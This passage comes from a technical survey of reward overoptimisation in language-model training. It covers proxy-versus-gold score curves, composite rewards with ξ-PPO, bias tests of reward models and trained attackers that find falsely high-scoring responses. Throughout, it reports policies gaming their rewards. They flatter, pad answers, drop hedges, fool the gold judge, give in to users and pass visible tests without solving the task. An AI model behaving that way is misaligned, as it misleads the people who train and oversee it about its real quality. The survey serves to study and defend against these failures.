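Raw gaps also depend on units. A reward model's score might run from −5 to 5 and a rubric score from 0 to 100, so their gaps from a gold score can't be compared directly. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores to average 0 under the starting policy and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They then rescaled each proxy so that its score differences matched the gold model's confidence about which response was better. After that, the gap measured how far the real improvement fell short of what the proxy predicted.

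Dividing by the standard deviation is simpler, but it exaggerates the gains of rare yes/no criteria. If half of the responses meet a criterion at the start, its score can rise by at most 1 standard deviation. If only 1% meet it, the score can rise by about 10 standard deviations. The gameability formula could then give the rarer criterion a far larger value even if both do the same damage. Gameability is useful for following one term as the pressure increases, but the gold gain is safer for comparing terms, provided it comes from the same whole-answer reference for all of them.

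Some scores can't be subtracted from one another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) rated policies with Elo, which turns the results of pairwise contests into ratings, as in chess. They calculated one set of ratings from the training judge's verdicts and another from the gold judge's. A rating of 1,000 in both sets does not mean that the judges agree, so policies can only be meaningfully compared within one set.

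KL is also a misleading horizontal axis for comparing best-of-n with RL, because RL reaches a much higher KL for a similar gain. In Gao and colleagues' RL runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of that movement may not have affected either the proxy or the gold score. The coefficients also can't be carried over from one method's formula to the other's. Putting term A's best-of-n coefficients into the RL formula would move its peak from a KL of 6.25 nats to about 3,000. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although RL at first needed a larger proxy gain for the same gold gain and later reached a higher peak. The gain in the term's own score is therefore a better axis for comparing the two.

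### Curves of other shapes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) identifies four possible shapes for the gold score's curve as optimisation increases under best-of-n and similar methods, so the score need not rise and then fall. The shape depends on how the gold score changes with the term's score among the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring responses.

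| Shape of the gold curve | Gold score among the lowest-scoring responses | Gold score among the highest-scoring responses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with the term | Rises with the term |
| Reward hacking (rise, then fall) | Rises with the term | Falls as the term rises |
| "Reward grokking" (fall, then rise) | Falls as the term rises | Rises with the term |
| Immediate decline | Falls as the term rises | Falls as the term rises |

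If true quality first falls and then rises as a term is optimised, the term would fail a test that uses only weak optimisation, even though it is useful under strong optimisation. The conditions at the high end agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors among the best responses matter most.

Khalaf and colleagues' claim that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded gold score is too strong. Suppose the gold score is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the term's score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold score is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.14 at n = 20 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. This curve turns twice, so a developer who sees one peak can't be sure that the curve won't rise again at larger n. The claim does hold if the gold score itself changes direction at most once as the term's score rises.

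The other qualification is that best-of-n starts from an average response, not from the worst one. If the gold score is u − 0.8u², where u is again the percentile, it rises up to the 62nd percentile and then falls. Best-of-n raises the average gold score from 0.23 at n = 1 to 0.27 at n = 3, after which it declines toward 0.20. With u − 1.2u², the gold score starts to fall at the 42nd percentile. The table would still predict a rise and then a fall, but the average gold score drops immediately, from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.07 at n = 2, because the gold score rises only among below-average responses and even best-of-2 shifts selection away from them.

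These examples also show a limitation of the formula d(α − βd), which keeps falling without end as d grows. The real gold score instead approaches that of the responses the term rates highest as n grows, and if the gold score has a minimum, it can't fall below that minimum. The formula describes the rise, the peak and the early decline well, but it is a poor guide far beyond the data.

Khalaf and colleagues found experimentally that true quality can change in more than one way as a proxy is optimised. They trained proxy reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold model, and in some runs added errors to 25% of the labels. With best-of-n on up to 12,600 responses per prompt, the gold score often rose and then fell. When a proxy conflicted with the gold score throughout, the best choice was not to optimise it at all.

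A gold score that stays flat while the optimised term rises is also a sign of gaming, and a developer who looks only for a falling gold score will miss it. Wahi reports that automatically revising the prompt in a production system raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not improved.

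### What moves the peak

Training a learned reward model on more data raises the peak gold reward reached by optimising against it, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gold gain rose linearly with √(log M), and this fit explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A linear fit in log M was almost as good for that proxy, but linear fits in M and √M were not.

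The 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling the largest dataset would raise it by less than 3%. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. The researchers added data by adding prompts, so more comparisons on the same prompts might help even less. They tested only selection and reweighting of fixed samples and did not train a policy.

How a language model judge reaches its verdict can matter as much as how accurate it is. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by votes. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which gave a verdict directly while others reasoned first. They optimised policies against each smaller judge with online DPO, an algorithm in which the judge picks the better of two new responses and the update makes that response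 more likely.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges at every size on a fixed test set, but policies trained against direct judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. By the end of training, those policies had fallen an average of 60 Elo points from their peak, compared with 130 for policies trained against reasoning judges. Even within one reasoning judge's training run, an intermediate version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

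The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The gold judge also gave direct verdicts and came from the same model family, so it may have shared preferences with the direct judges. When a larger judge from that family compared the best outputs, those from direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated policy's stories opened with the same line, which suggests that a high rating did not always mean good writing. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, in which policies trained against reasoning judges kept gaining gold score, but those policies had learned to fool the gold judge.

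Policy size may also matter. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, true quality peaked at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and about step 460, near the end of the run, for the two smaller policies. Gao and colleagues found almost no effect of policy size, but they located the peak by KL divergence, and a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

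Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments further complicate these findings. They trained policies of three sizes on medical and on science rubrics with the same training judge, and tested them on separate benchmarks. The table compares each run's highest gold score with its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Medical: share lost | Science: peak | Science: late average | Science: share lost |
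|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18% | 50.3 | 34.4 | 32% |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 17% | 63.2 | 41.6 | 34% |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 10% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 25% |

Here the largest policy lost the smallest share of its peak score in both subjects. Since the studies' results conflict, a developer should run the test on the policy they will train with the full reward, or on one of similar size.

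The difference between subjects is larger. The 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell by a quarter on the science benchmark and by a tenth on the medical one. The two rewards would look about equally robust if judged only by when the scores peaked, which was around step 200 for science and step 240 for medicine. The benchmarks and rubrics both differ, so the judge's errors may not fully explain the gap. Each rubric score is also a weighted sum of many criteria, so a single curve for the total cannot show which of them the policy exploited.

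## Where each term stops being useful, alone and in combination

Single-term curves show where each term stops being useful when it is the only one rewarded. The developer will later train on all the terms together, and that point may shift for one term as the others change. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this with two terms in what was, to their knowledge, the first study of overoptimisation in composite rewards.

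### Two terms and a constructed gold score

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained to write the next line in conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. Both reward terms compare the policy's line with the original line. METEOR, a metric from machine translation, scores how much the two lines overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent term uses a classifier that sorts lines into categories such as giving information or asking a question. It gives 1 if both lines fall into the same category and 0 otherwise.

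Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used an average of six other text metrics as the gold score. Three (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) measure overlap with the transcript, and three measure the variety and length of the policy's output. The researchers rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, averaged each group of three, and then averaged the two results.

The experiment uses metrics chosen so that Goodhart's law would hold for both terms, and its score was not intended to model human preferences. It can therefore show how two proxy points relate to each other when both exist, but not how often real terms have one.

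The researchers used PPO to train five policies on each term alone, with different random seeds and no KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The paper marks each term's separate proxy point on its plots but does not give a number.

### The joint proxy point

A policy trained on METEOR alone can still be scored on intent, and vice versa. Moskovitz and colleagues recorded both scores and the evaluation score 20 times per run, for a total of 200 measurements over ten runs. They then used least squares to fit a degree-10 polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two terms. Such a polynomial can rise steeply where there are no data, so they excluded regions with few measurements and took the highest remaining point. This point differed from the proxy points found for each term separately. In later training, they used targets of 0.23 for METEOR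 and 0.48 for intent.

They attribute the difference to correlation between the terms. If training on METEOR also changes the intent score, a curve of evaluation score against METEOR mixes the effects of both changes.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Let a and b be the gains in terms A and B, and let the gain in gold score be 2a − a² + 4b − b². The gold gain peaks at a = 1 for any value of b, and at b = 2 for any value of a. Suppose, however, that optimising either term also moves the other. The table shows the best values of a and b that single-term tests would then find, and the gold gain if a developer used those two values as targets.

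| Effect on the other term, per point gained | A's peak when optimised alone | B's peak when optimised alone | Gold gain with both as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.00 |
| Rises by half a point | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.64 |
| Falls by half a point | 0 | 1.2 | 3.36 |

When the terms rise together, A looks useful up to 1.6 because the improvement in B hides the damage from A. When raising one term lowers the other, optimising A lowers the gold score from the start, so a developer would probably discard it, although it could have added a full point.

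In this example, each term contributes to the gold score independently. Terms can also interact, so that the best value of one depends on the value of another. For instance, more detail may improve an answer only while the answer stays on topic. The proxy point of such a term changes with the values of the other terms, so a test that holds the other terms' weights at zero finds only one of many proxy points.

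Moskovitz and colleagues did not vary the correlation between their terms, so they haven't shown that correlation moved the maximum. An interaction between the terms or an error in the fit could also have moved it. A degree-10 polynomial in two variables has 66 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 200 measurements, all from policies trained on one term. No individual run reached the predicted maximum. The researchers also found the maximum in the same region when they refitted the surface with only five measurements per run, but this is weak reassurance because 50 measurements can't determine 66 coefficients.

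Any developer can score every saved policy on all the terms, not just the one being optimised, without extra training runs. The scores show which terms move together. If optimising a term barely changes the others, its separate proxy point is a reasonable first estimate, although this test can still miss an interaction.

### Training each term up to its limit

A fixed weight continues to reward increases in a term after the term has passed its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights change during training, so that each term would rise to its threshold and stay there. Their most successful method, which they call ξ-PPO, looks for the policy closest to the starting policy that meets every threshold exactly:

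minimise KL, subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for each term i

Here vᵢ is the policy's average score on term i and θᵢ is that term's threshold. The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each condition a Lagrange multiplier, ξᵢ, which acts as an adjustable weight. Training then works with a single quantity:

L = −KL + Σ ξᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ)

Each policy update is meant to raise L, and each multiplier update lowers it. Suppose METEOR is at 0.20 and its threshold is 0.23. Then vᵢ − θᵢ is negative, so a larger multiplier lowers L. METEOR's weight therefore grows, and the next policy updates push METEOR up. Once METEOR passes 0.23, the weight shrinks and can become negative, in which case training pushes METEOR back down.

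The researchers limited each multiplier to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. They weighted closeness to the starting policy by 2 minus the sum of the two multipliers. If the multipliers are 0.6 for intent and −0.2 for METEOR, closeness gets a weight of 1.6. Closeness therefore gets more weight when less is needed to hold the other two terms at their thresholds.

They compared five methods, each with five seeds.

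| Method | What training aims for | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest fixed weighted sum, with a KL limit | Below the two best |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest squared distance from the thresholds, with fixed weights | Below the two best |
| All-PPO | Highest fixed weighted sum, with a KL limit and no term above its threshold | Below the two best |
| μ-PPO | Closest policy with every term at or above its threshold | Second |
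| ξ-PPO | Closest policy with every term exactly at its threshold | Slightly ahead of μ-PPO by the end |

The comparison was fair to ordinary PPO because the researchers tried ten settings of its weights, as many runs as they had used to find the proxy points, and kept the best. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its threshold, which may explain the small gap between the two leading methods. All-PPO rewards increases in the same scores that its constraints hold down. The researchers think this made it unstable. In an example run, its weights and scores swung widely.

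ξ-PPO also scored higher with the joint proxy points as thresholds than with the two separate ones. This is the best evidence in the study that single-term tests can mislead, because it doesn't depend on trusting the fitted surface. Whatever the reason for the difference, the joint estimates produced better policies.

Moving the thresholds by 10% in either direction made the results worse. With lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, training put too little weight on staying close to the starting policy and pushed the terms beyond the point where they were useful. But 10% is a large change here, because it moves the intent threshold by about 0.05 and the plot of the single-term intent runs spans only about 0.44 to 0.50. The test shows that the thresholds matter, but not how precisely a developer needs to know them.

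Adjusting the weights during training also made the results less sensitive to training length. In runs three times as long, with three seeds, ξ-PPO held its evaluation score better than PPO with weights tuned for the shorter run. One ξ-PPO run still became unstable after about twice the original length. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its evaluation score dropped.

### Finding the thresholds in one run

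Finding the joint proxy point takes ten runs and using it takes one more, for a total of about 1.4 million training steps. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps, using the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which needs only the gold score at each point it tries, not the slope.

With two terms, the algorithm keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form the corners of a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy until it reaches each pair, and the algorithm compares the evaluation scores measured there. It then replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the far side of the other two. If the new pair is the best so far, the algorithm tries a longer step in the same direction. If the new pair is poor, the algorithm tries one closer in or shrinks the triangle.

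The search reached a strong evaluation score with less than a fifth of the steps. Some runs found the highest point of the fitted surface, but at least one settled on a lower peak. The starting triangle mattered a lot because random thresholds often required combinations that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers therefore started close to the untrained policy's own scores. They also capped the time spent on any one pair of thresholds at an eighth of the run. They caution that the range of reachable pairs was small, so the first triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a good one.

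The researchers repeated the search with BLEU as a third reward term and three seeds. The search beat PPO with a third as many steps, even though PPO had 15 tuning runs. But BLEU is also one of the six metrics in the gold score used for evaluation. Unless the researchers changed that score for this test, they were rewarding part of it directly, which makes BLEU an unusually safe third term.

### How far the results carry

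The main experiment covers two terms, one dataset and a model far smaller than those developers train today. The lack of human ratings is a more serious gap, because a higher evaluation score did not always mean a sensible reply. In one sample conversation, a patient complains of a sore throat and a headache, and the μ-PPO policy's reply begins "What's wrong with your food?" The paper lists an evaluation score of 0.67 beside that reply and 0.64 beside the PPO policy's.

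Every method in the study also needs some access to the gold score, either to choose fixed weights or to find thresholds. A developer could get this access by occasionally pausing training to have people or a stronger model grade a sample of responses.

### A learned reward model held at its proxy point

METEOR is a fixed formula, whereas many terms in current rewards are learned models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reused ξ-PPO with a single learned reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the gold score and labelled the data for proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They used these proxies to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. To find the proxy point, they ran PPO without a KL penalty several times, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall,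 and kept the most conservative value.

The method held the proxy reward near its threshold as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimisation begins. Many policies can have the same average proxy reward. During training, a policy can lose reward by giving fewer good answers and regain it by giving more bad answers that the reward model overrates.

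Their analysis of ordinary PPO training suggests how this could happen. Responses containing tokens that would have been very unlikely in the reward model's training data became more common as training went on. In comparisons between these responses and the starting policy's, the proxy agreed with the gold model on only 58–62% of pairs across three repeated runs, versus 72–76% for other responses. A given proxy reward may therefore reflect lower quality late in training than it did earlier.

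ξ-PPO also produced the most erratic response lengths of the methods they compared. Dai and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method, which penalises those unlikely tokens and reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. They also changed how ξ-PPO limits its multipliers, because their runs had fewer steps. Someone who set out to make ξ-PPO work might have got more from it. Even so, a developer who holds a term at its proxy point should continue to check the gold score.

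### Terms that fail alone but work together

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built rewards from simple features to see which combinations would also raise the score of a strong reward model. They used three main features:

- length, the number of words divided by 100;
- non-repetition, the share of three-word sequences in the response that are distinct;
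- relevance, the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response.

They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO for up to 5,000 steps on the Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm datasets. Every 500 steps, they scored responses to 805 prompts with both the feature reward and StarlingRM-34B, a reward model whose output served as the gold score.

When Kim and Seo rewarded length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and fell for the rest of training. Singhal and colleagues had earlier reported that rewarding length worked well, but their runs lasted 400 steps at most. Kim and Seo suggest that those runs ended before the decline. Rewarding relevance alone failed in much the same way.

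Multiplying the features together changed the result. The table gives the rank correlation between the feature reward and the gold score during training. A value near 1 means the two rose together throughout.

| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Different rewards for open and closed questions | 0.99 | 0.97 |

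A developer who tested length and relevance separately would have found both easy to game and might have dropped them. Together with the repetition check, they made a useful reward. Because the runs included a KL penalty, their peaks can't be compared directly with those reported by Moskovitz and colleagues, but the runs show the same problem in a more extreme form.

Multiplication probably helps because 100 extra words then add little reward to an off-topic or repetitive response, whereas a sum would reward them regardless. When Kim and Seo added the features of their final reward instead of multiplying them, the average response grew from 165 to 199 tokens. The share of responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a fixed opponent's fell only from 37.2% to 36.2%, within sampling error for 805 prompts. Scores on a separate set of language tasks fell from 34.9 to 31.4.

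In the last row of the table, the reward depends on the type of prompt. GPT-4 sorted the prompts into open questions, such as how to make a good first impression, and closed ones, such as how many films a series has. For closed questions, the reward replaced length and relevance to the prompt with similarity to a reference answer. When the researchers assigned the types at random, the score on the separate language tasks dropped from 34.9 to 28.4. Length is evidently useful for some prompts and harmful for others. A proxy point averaged over all prompts would therefore be too low for open questions and too high for closed ones, so a developer should look at the curves for different kinds of prompt separately.

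These results depend heavily on the gold model, because Kim and Seo added features to it step by step until its score rose steadily. That model has faults too. When they used it directly as the reward on AlpacaFarm, the resulting policy won more comparisons than any other they trained on that dataset, but the policy's score on the separate language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3.

### Rewards with many terms

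Kim and Seo used more than two terms but did not locate a proxy point for each. Fitting a full surface, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, quickly becomes impractical as terms are added. A degree-10 polynomial has 66 coefficients for two reward terms but 184,756 for ten. With ten terms, the Nelder–Mead search would need eleven sets of thresholds to begin, and the policy would have to train toward each set.

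A quadratic surface is simpler and more realistic, but with ten terms it still has 66 coefficients, 45 of which describe how pairs of terms interact. Single-term runs provide little information about a pair unless both scores change. The developer could start with the single-term runs, see which scores change together, and add a few runs that optimise those pairs jointly. Pairs that are likely to interact for an obvious reason, such as length and relevance, are worth running jointly even if optimising one doesn't change the other's score.

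## Testing learned reward models with controlled edits and trained attackers

Optimising against a learned reward model alone shows how much damage it can do, but the resulting curve doesn't show which feature of the responses earned the undeserved reward. To test the reward model directly, a developer can change one feature of a response and see how far the score moves, or train a second model to search for bad responses that score well.

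### Changing one feature at a time

A developer who suspects that a reward model favours flattery can test this with a controlled edit. The developer takes one response, adds flattery, leaves everything else unchanged, and scores both versions. This is more reliable than comparing the average scores of existing flattering and plain responses, because the flattering ones may also be longer or better formatted, and the developer would then mistake the effect of those features for the effect of flattery.

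Language models can write the edited versions, but they also make changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each response twice. The first rewrite, y′, switches the feature, and the second, y″, switches it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so both sides of the comparison contain the corrected typos. For a response that originally has the feature, the effect of the feature on the score is:

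effect = R(x, y″) − R(x, y′)

If the original response lacks the feature, y′ is the version that has it, so the order of subtraction is reversed. The average of these differences over many responses is the estimate for the reward model.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows the scores for two of their examples.

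| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect using one rewrite | Effect using two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

The typos caused the entire one-point drop in score, but with a single rewrite, the drop appears to come from starting with a vowel. On the full set of reviews, the estimate of the vowel's effect from two rewrites stayed near zero no matter how many typos the researchers added.

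The method costs only about $60 for two rewrites of 25,000 reviews. It assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these side effects influence the score independently of the feature. A rewriter that adds new facts whenever it lengthens a response violates the first assumption, so someone should read a sample of the rewrites.

On real reward models, the two-rewrite method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison did. Some apparent length bias may therefore come from the responses used in the test. One reward model, designed to correct biases in another, reduced length bias by less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity.

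### Comparing edits with human preferences

A term's gameability under an edit is the change in its score minus the change in human ratings, because a higher score isn't a sign of gaming if the edit improves the response. If flattery raises the score by 0.8 standard deviations and lowers human ratings by 0.1, the term's gameability under that edit is 0.9. If a list format raises both by 0.5, the gameability is zero.

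In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements on edited pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature, rewrote the answers twice as in RATE, and took the majority verdict of three people on each pair. They then tested four reward models trained on the same preference data and reported two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the edited response higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority about whether the edited response is better.

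When comparing responses with and without lists, the reward models' choices in the study mostly matched people's. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the two differed on only 12.6% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than 50% of pairs.

Neither rate directly measures what a policy can exploit, which is the share of pairs in which the edit raises the model's score but people don't prefer the result. Miscalibration counts disagreements in both directions, and the gap between the model's skew and the human skew is the difference between the two directions. The exploitable share is therefore:

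exploitable share = (miscalibration + model skew − human skew) / 2

For lists, the reward models and people had equal skew, so the exploitable share is 6.3%. For flattery, the models' skew was slightly below the human one, so flattery would pass a test based on averages. But miscalibration was 40.6%, so flattery may have received undeserved reward in up to a fifth of pairs. A policy could learn to flatter only on the kinds of question where flattery raises its reward. The true share is probably lower, because the majority vote of three people is noisy and even a perfect grader would sometimes disagree with it.

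The preference data partly explains these biases. When only one of two training responses used a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned these mild tendencies into strong ones. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

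Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated version of the feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models hadn't overvalued either feature before retraining and now penalised both too much.

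### Biases that reverse or move

Several newer reward models have overcorrected for length in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. A developer who assumes that every reward model favours length would add a length penalty and make this fault worse.

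All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher, the opposite of what a developer would want. Training on such a term rewards a policy for dropping its hedges whether or not its answers are correct.

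The researchers reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward model. They found the direction in its internal representation that separates, for example, hedged from direct answers, and removed it before the model calculated the score. This worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer among several options, but not well for flattery or a preference for particular language models' writing styles, which don't correspond to any single direction.

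Repairing one bias can also push optimisation toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this effect and notes that flattery and length are statistically associated in model responses. It adds that longer answers can be more informative, so a repair that removes every link between length and reward would remove some useful signal. After any repair, the developer should repeat the edits for all the features, not only the one the repair targeted.

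### Features that nobody thought to test

Controlled edits can only test features that someone has listed. These lists are growing. *BiasReducer* (2026), for instance, tests reward models for seven superficial preferences, including appeals to authority, sentiment and concreteness. But any reasonable list would still miss features that nobody would think to test, such as mentions of goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI also compared training outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets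 it audited, the personality reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them.

The comparison held the task fixed but not the rest of the response, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled edit. Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the score difference. The case still shows that a reward term can affect behaviour on prompts it doesn't cover. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. A developer who measures a term that covers few prompts should also check the optimised policy on other prompts.

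Software can suggest candidates for testing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then tested them with edits and discarded those that failed. Six remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. The method starts from ordinary responses, so it can miss weaknesses that appear only in unusual ones.

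### Training an attacker to find false high scores

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for unusual responses with RL. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores well and a second reward model scores badly. Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker maximises:

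R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T(x), and R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to prompt x. A response that scores below it receives a large penalty, C, so the attacker first has to learn to reach the threshold. After that, it can increase its reward most by lowering R₂, because λ is about 10. With λ = 10, a good response that both models score at 1 gets a reward of −9, while a response that scores 0.5 with the target and −3 with the second model gets 30.5.

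The search uses the second model because nobody can check every response by hand. If two competent reward models disagree sharply, at least one is wrong, and the response is probably unlike anything in their training data. Bukharin and colleagues keep a response only if it scores above T(x) and the models' disagreement on it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above their average disagreement on the starting policy's responses.

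They tested this filter with a gold reward model. Among ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05). Among the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Large disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a false high score, but small disagreement provides little information about quality. The filter also misses any bad response that both models overrate.

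The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the success rates according to people and two language model judges.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Type of bad response that scored well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
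| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Long text with nonsense in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

The Skywork model is clearly the easiest to attack, but the results don't settle the order of the other two. People found slightly more successful attacks against the 70-billion-parameter model than against the other, while Llama 405B found far fewer. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may fool language model judges too. The attackers also used different second reward models. For the 70-billion-parameter target it was an in-house model, and for the other two targets it was the 70-billion-parameter model. A fair comparison between terms would use the same second model for every target.

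Attacks on one of these models rarely worked on another, so a developer can't assume that test results for one learned term apply to the others.

To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to its training data, each paired with a better ordinary response, and retrained it from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the original, although their best quality was only slightly higher. The reward model's benchmark accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of the benefit. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the attacker's responses resemble one another.

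### An attacker that must also avoid detection

Repeated prompts and missing punctuation are easy for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploits that are harder to spot. They train an attacker, the Hacker, alongside a detector, the Auditor, while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker maximises the average of:

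R(x, y) + λ·log A(x, y) − β·KL

The first part is the reward model's score. In the second, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuinely good, so a response that looks like an exploit loses reward. With the researchers' value of λ = 0.5, the response loses 0.05 if A is 0.9 and 2.3 if A is 0.01. The third part, the KL divergence from the starting policy, keeps the Hacker from producing gibberish.

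Nothing in this objective directly penalises quality, so the Hacker could learn to write good answers, but the yield of verified exploits was still 0.71. When the researchers instead multiplied the reward by a power of A, the Hacker drifted toward good answers and the yield fell to 0.44, which reflects a weaker attacker rather than a sounder reward model.

The Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of a response instead of its final score. Its good examples are responses that people preferred. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, and the researchers give most weight to those that beat the preferred response on reward but have a different internal representation. In a test on 500 good responses and 500 exploits with similarly high rewards, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for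 the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits.

The trained Auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious responses while a new policy trains. Beigi and colleagues tested this on three known problems: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, writing overlong summaries, and passing visible tests without solving the programming task. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

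| Training | Gives in to the user | Response length | Games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| PPO, reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 tokens | 36.4% |
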